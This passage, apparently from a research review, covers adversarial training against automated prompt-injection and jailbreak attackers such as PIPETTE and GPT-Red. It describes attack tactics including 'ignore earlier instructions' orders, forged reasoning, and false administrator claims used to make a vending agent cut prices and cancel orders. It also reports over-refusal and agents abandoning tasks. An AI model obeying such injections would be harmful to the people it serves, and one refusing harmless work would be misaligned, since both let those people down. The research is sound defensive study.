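| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.18% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.32% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 41.07% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and supplied 7,132 injections, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. Yet reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections left the model less robust. Attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 test tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) after training on RL-Hammer's injections, though this gap could be due to chance. The other three comparisons between the two attackers differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. The results are good evidence that doubling an attacker's success doesn't necessarily make its attacks more useful for training, but only weak evidence that it makes them less useful.

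He et al. blame mode collapse, in which an attacker can produce thousands of injections that all use the same strategy. Training for both older attackers encourages variety only in the text, and RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their attacker could earn its bonus for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

### A reward for tactics not yet found

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for successful injections that its past discoveries can't explain. To calculate the reward, a language model first describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system turns these descriptions into embeddings and looks for a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce them. It does this by minimizing

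½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Here *X* holds the embeddings of the descriptions, *D* holds the components, and Γ records how much of each component goes into each description. The first term is small when the mixtures of components are close to the original embeddings. The second term penalizes every component used, so each description relies on only a few. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

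When a new injection succeeds, the system finds the known components that best reproduce its description. A language model then grades how fully they explain the injection, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. The extra reward is

*r* = *s* × (1 − *e*)

where *s* is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed, and *e* is the grade. Suppose a rephrased version of an old strategy gets a grade of 0.9 and a new strategy gets 0.2. If both work, the first earns 0.1 and the second 0.8. Gibberish that fails earns nothing, however original it is.

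The system periodically rebuilds the set of components, so a new strategy stops earning the bonus once it is familiar. It also keeps the earlier descriptions so that the attacker can't return to an old strategy later and earn the bonus again.

The models trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the most robust in all four settings. PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most training tasks, so an attacker doesn't have to give up success to gain variety. He and colleagues checked coverage by grading how well each attacker's components explained the forged-chat injections used in the test. RL-Hammer's grades levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3 4B and 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77. This is consistent with variety producing the gains, but PIPETTE also supplied the most injections, and nobody has compared the grades with human judgments.

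Something similar seems to hold for refusals. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a jailbreak's success rate is a poor guide to how much safer a model will become when trained on it. The paper gives each attack a Shapley score, which is the average improvement from adding it to different sets of other attacks. For example, training on villain personas or expert personas alone might cut harmful answers by 20 points, while training on both might cut them by only 22. Each persona attack would then add 20 points if added first and 2 if added second, for a score of 11. If translation always added 15 points, it would score higher than either persona attack, even though it achieves less on its own.

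### Robustness without training on the tactic

Some results look more as if training repaired a general weakness. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on unlabeled prompts by rewarding its own confidence. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B resisted an average of 99.6% of jailbreaks across 20 attack methods, 17.9 percentage points more than before, and it scored above 90% against every method. If the training covered none of those methods, they probably have something in common that the training changed. But the model could also get these scores by refusing more often in general, so interpreting them requires a test on harmless prompts.

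Other attempts have had narrower effects. When Kim, Park and Choi trained a model to refuse unfinished harmful prompts, most of the endings held out from training became slightly more effective at eliciting harmful responses. Self-RedTeam's defenders improved much less against attacks spread over several turns than against PAIR.

These mixed results don't settle whether the tactics exploit the same weakness in models. The method that worked best across tactics didn't train models on any particular one, while methods that trained on a few tactics mostly improved resistance to attacks of a similar form. Models may have a general ability to recognize harm that narrow training does little to strengthen.

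### Whether new jailbreaks recombine old ones

He and colleagues adapted their components from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper by Dabas and colleagues on whether new jailbreaks mostly recombine known skills. If they do, defending against them is more manageable, because developers can learn the components of future attacks from past ones. According to He and colleagues' summary of the paper, jailbreak prompts do break down into recurring strategies, and robustness to unseen attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number.

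People who test models already distinguish single tactics from combinations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the basic moves primitives and their combinations composites. Primitives include personas and false appeals to authority, which support a request, and encodings, which change its form. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, mostly from experienced red-teamers, also range from single tricks to combinations of several strategies.

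PIPETTE's grades roughly show how much of a new attack is familiar. Its components explained much, but not all, of the unseen forged-chat injections. RL-Hammer's components explained far less, so whether an attack counts as a recombination depends on how much the collection already covers. It also depends on how broad the components are, since one as vague as "pretends that something is true" could explain almost any attack.

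Even if every new jailbreak used only familiar tactics, training on each tactic separately might not be enough. Some tactics work far better together than apart, as Hajizadeh found with GPT-4o. To test this, researchers could train one model on each tactic alone and another on some combinations, then try both on combinations neither had seen. If the first model did as well as the second, developers could concentrate on finding new tactics, but if it did much worse, they would have to train on combinations too.

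### New attackers: GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in July 2026, is the largest published attempt to make a model robust by training it against an automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent OpenAI production model.

In each round of training, the system picks a task, a defending model, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one email, one search result or an unprotected file. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tests it on the defender, and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks reject any final version that a real attacker couldn't have planted. The defender then continues its task with the injection in place, and the outcome determines both models' rewards.

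In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders with different strengths reduced this, because no single strategy worked on all of them. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by training an attacker against nine fixed models and then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many failed to transfer. The attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses, so at least some of its tactics reflected the target rather than its own tendencies.

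The attacks also changed in a regular order. Early in training, GPT-Red mostly wrote blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. Later it began to write text that imitated the defender's reasoning, so the defender treated the planted text as something it had already worked out. In controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. A log of only the final attacks would omit the tactics that stopped working during training.

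GPT-Red did better than people in scenarios from the prompt injection contest described by Dziemian and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written injections with ones that models wrote to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it couldn't test its attacks, and better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best. However, GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models, and GPT-5.1 is from the same family. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't find.

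In a test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item to sell at a loss, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this by posing as an administrator and inventing details to support the claim, so false authority evidently still works outside benchmarks.

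### GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks and domains

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which newer models have since replaced. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to each production model since GPT-5.2.

| Held-out test | GPT-5.6's result |
|---|---|
| Strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, unseen datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
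| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Injections written by people for the contest | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Forged reasoning in chat messages | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The attacks in the first row were selected because they had worked, so its figures may look poor next to the others. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and was tested on the stronger half. The second row suggests that an attacker who had to write something new would have a harder time. The coding tasks are the most interesting part of the first row because the model resisted more than half of the attacks despite having no injection training in that domain.

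None of these tests uses a tactic that was cleanly held out of training. Wallace and colleagues split GPT-Red's attacks by strength, so the same tactic could appear in both halves. GPT-Red often used forged reasoning, so GPT-5.6 had probably been trained on many examples of it. The attacks in the second row came from the same attacker that supplied the training data. The human injections came from different attackers, but those people wrote them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

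The comparison with GPT-5.1 also reflects every other change OpenAI made between the two models. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the attacker better. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model separately against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to held-out chat injections.

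Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, and training may not improve refusals of jailbreaks as much. The instruction hierarchy gives an agent one rule that works whether an injection uses a persona, a false approval or a forged chain of reasoning. With jailbreaks, the model has no such rule and has to judge each answer.

GPT-Red trained on some jailbreaks, using a scoring guide that measured how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. The system threw out attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, since these would give the user nothing new. But Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several turns and attacks that use images. Resistance to jailbreaks also doesn't always improve from one release to the next. In the 2026 red-team study of three Anthropic models, the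 newest, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to jailbreak.

### Why safety may transfer less well than ability

A model that learns to do a new kind of task may not learn to do it safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem comes partly from the nature of safety itself and would remain even if training on the tasks a developer covered were perfect.

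Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. Suppose two tasks differ by 0.1 and the best ways of doing them differ by 0.2. The ratio is 2, and an agent that has learned one task can make a reasonable guess at the other. If the best safe ways of doing them differ by 5, the ratio is 50, and a guess based on the first task could be badly wrong. A function with a larger constant is generally harder to learn from a limited set of examples.

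They proved a result for a simple control problem, in which an agent steers a system whose next state depends linearly on its current state and the agent's action. The safe version of the agent also has to perform well under the worst disturbances allowed. If *K* is the function from a task to the best way of controlling the system, then under certain conditions

Lip(*K*<sub>safe</sub>) ≥ [α³ / (‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖))] × Lip(*K*<sub>unsafe</sub>)

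Here *A* describes how the current state carries over to the next one, *B* how actions affect the state, and *R* how heavily actions are penalized. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the extremes of these three align. If α, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ are all 1, the expression in square brackets is 1/(6‖*A*‖). When ‖*A*‖ is 0.01, the safe constant must be at least 16.7 times the unsafe one. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.25, this lower bound falls to 0.67 times, which doesn't establish that safety is harder. In simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe version.

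The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. A simulated quadcopter learned both kinds of flying well on the training destinations. On new destinations, its average error was 24.8 after copying the teacher that ignored safety, 144.7 after copying one that avoided forbidden areas, and 194.2 after copying one that prepared for disturbances.

The result was similar when a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, imitated GPT-5.2 in customer-management software. The safe teacher took precautions such as warning the user about an invalid email address. On familiar tasks, the imitation error was 16.5 with the safe teacher and 15.8 with the unsafe one. On new tasks, it rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher but only to 16.9 with the unsafe one. This is probably because the steps for creating a customer record hardly change between tasks, while the precautions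 depend on what the record contains.

None of these agents faced a jailbreak, and the errors measure how closely an agent copied its teacher, not how much harm it did. The language model was also very small and learned only by imitation. Still, the theory offers one explanation for why models can apply their skills to disguised requests without applying their safety training. It also implies that adding more examples of the same tactics may help only a little. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for internal representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution.

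### The cost in over-refusal and unfinished work

The WildJailbreak results suggest that training only on disguised harmful requests is a bad tradeoff. By a rough estimate, if a model trained this way received 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, all written with jailbreak tactics, it would answer 10 of the harmful prompts and refuse 548 of the harmless ones. A model also trained on harmless lookalikes would answer 25 and refuse 28. The first model would give 15 fewer harmful answers but refuse 520 more harmless prompts, and it is also much weaker against jailbreaks that people wrote.

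Attack success rates alone would make LLM-LAT look like the best defence in the comparison by Liu, Jiang and colleagues. It almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, that share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. After self-play, both models answered about 95% or more of the harmless questions.

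Refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused to create a website because it would feature debatable content. Such mistakes suggest the models were reacting to alarming words or topics.

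The lack of correlation holds across different models, some of which had better training than others. Within a single model, more refusal data can still reduce harmful answers while increasing over-refusal, as it did when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests. The comparison across models does suggest that better training data can reduce one without increasing the other.

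For agents, the equivalent of over-refusal is abandoning a legitimate task. An agent that avoids hijacking by stopping whenever it reads something suspicious can't summarize an inbox that contains one malicious email. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before any training against injections and 15.5% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks.

He and colleagues reduced this loss by changing how the defender learns. Before each action, their agent checks whether the text it just read contains an instruction and whether its next step serves the user's goal. During training, the system also scores each token the agent writes by comparing the token's probability when the agent is told to ignore the injection with its probability when the agent is told to obey it. These scores reward the parts of the agent's work that help the user. A single score for the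 whole task would treat stopping early and obeying the attacker as the same failure. Trained with this method on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

The full method also worked on stronger models. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate of the more effective search attack fell from 92.5% to 10.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed went from 50.5% to 49.5%. He and colleagues used a small attacker model in these tests and ran the attack and defence stages only once. They didn't retrain the attacker against the hardened model, so they could have missed new weaknesses that the training created. OpenAI's repeated rounds of self-play address that problem better, but Wallace and colleagues publish no over-refusal figures for GPT-5.6, so it's unclear whether making the model more robust also made it refuse more harmless requests.
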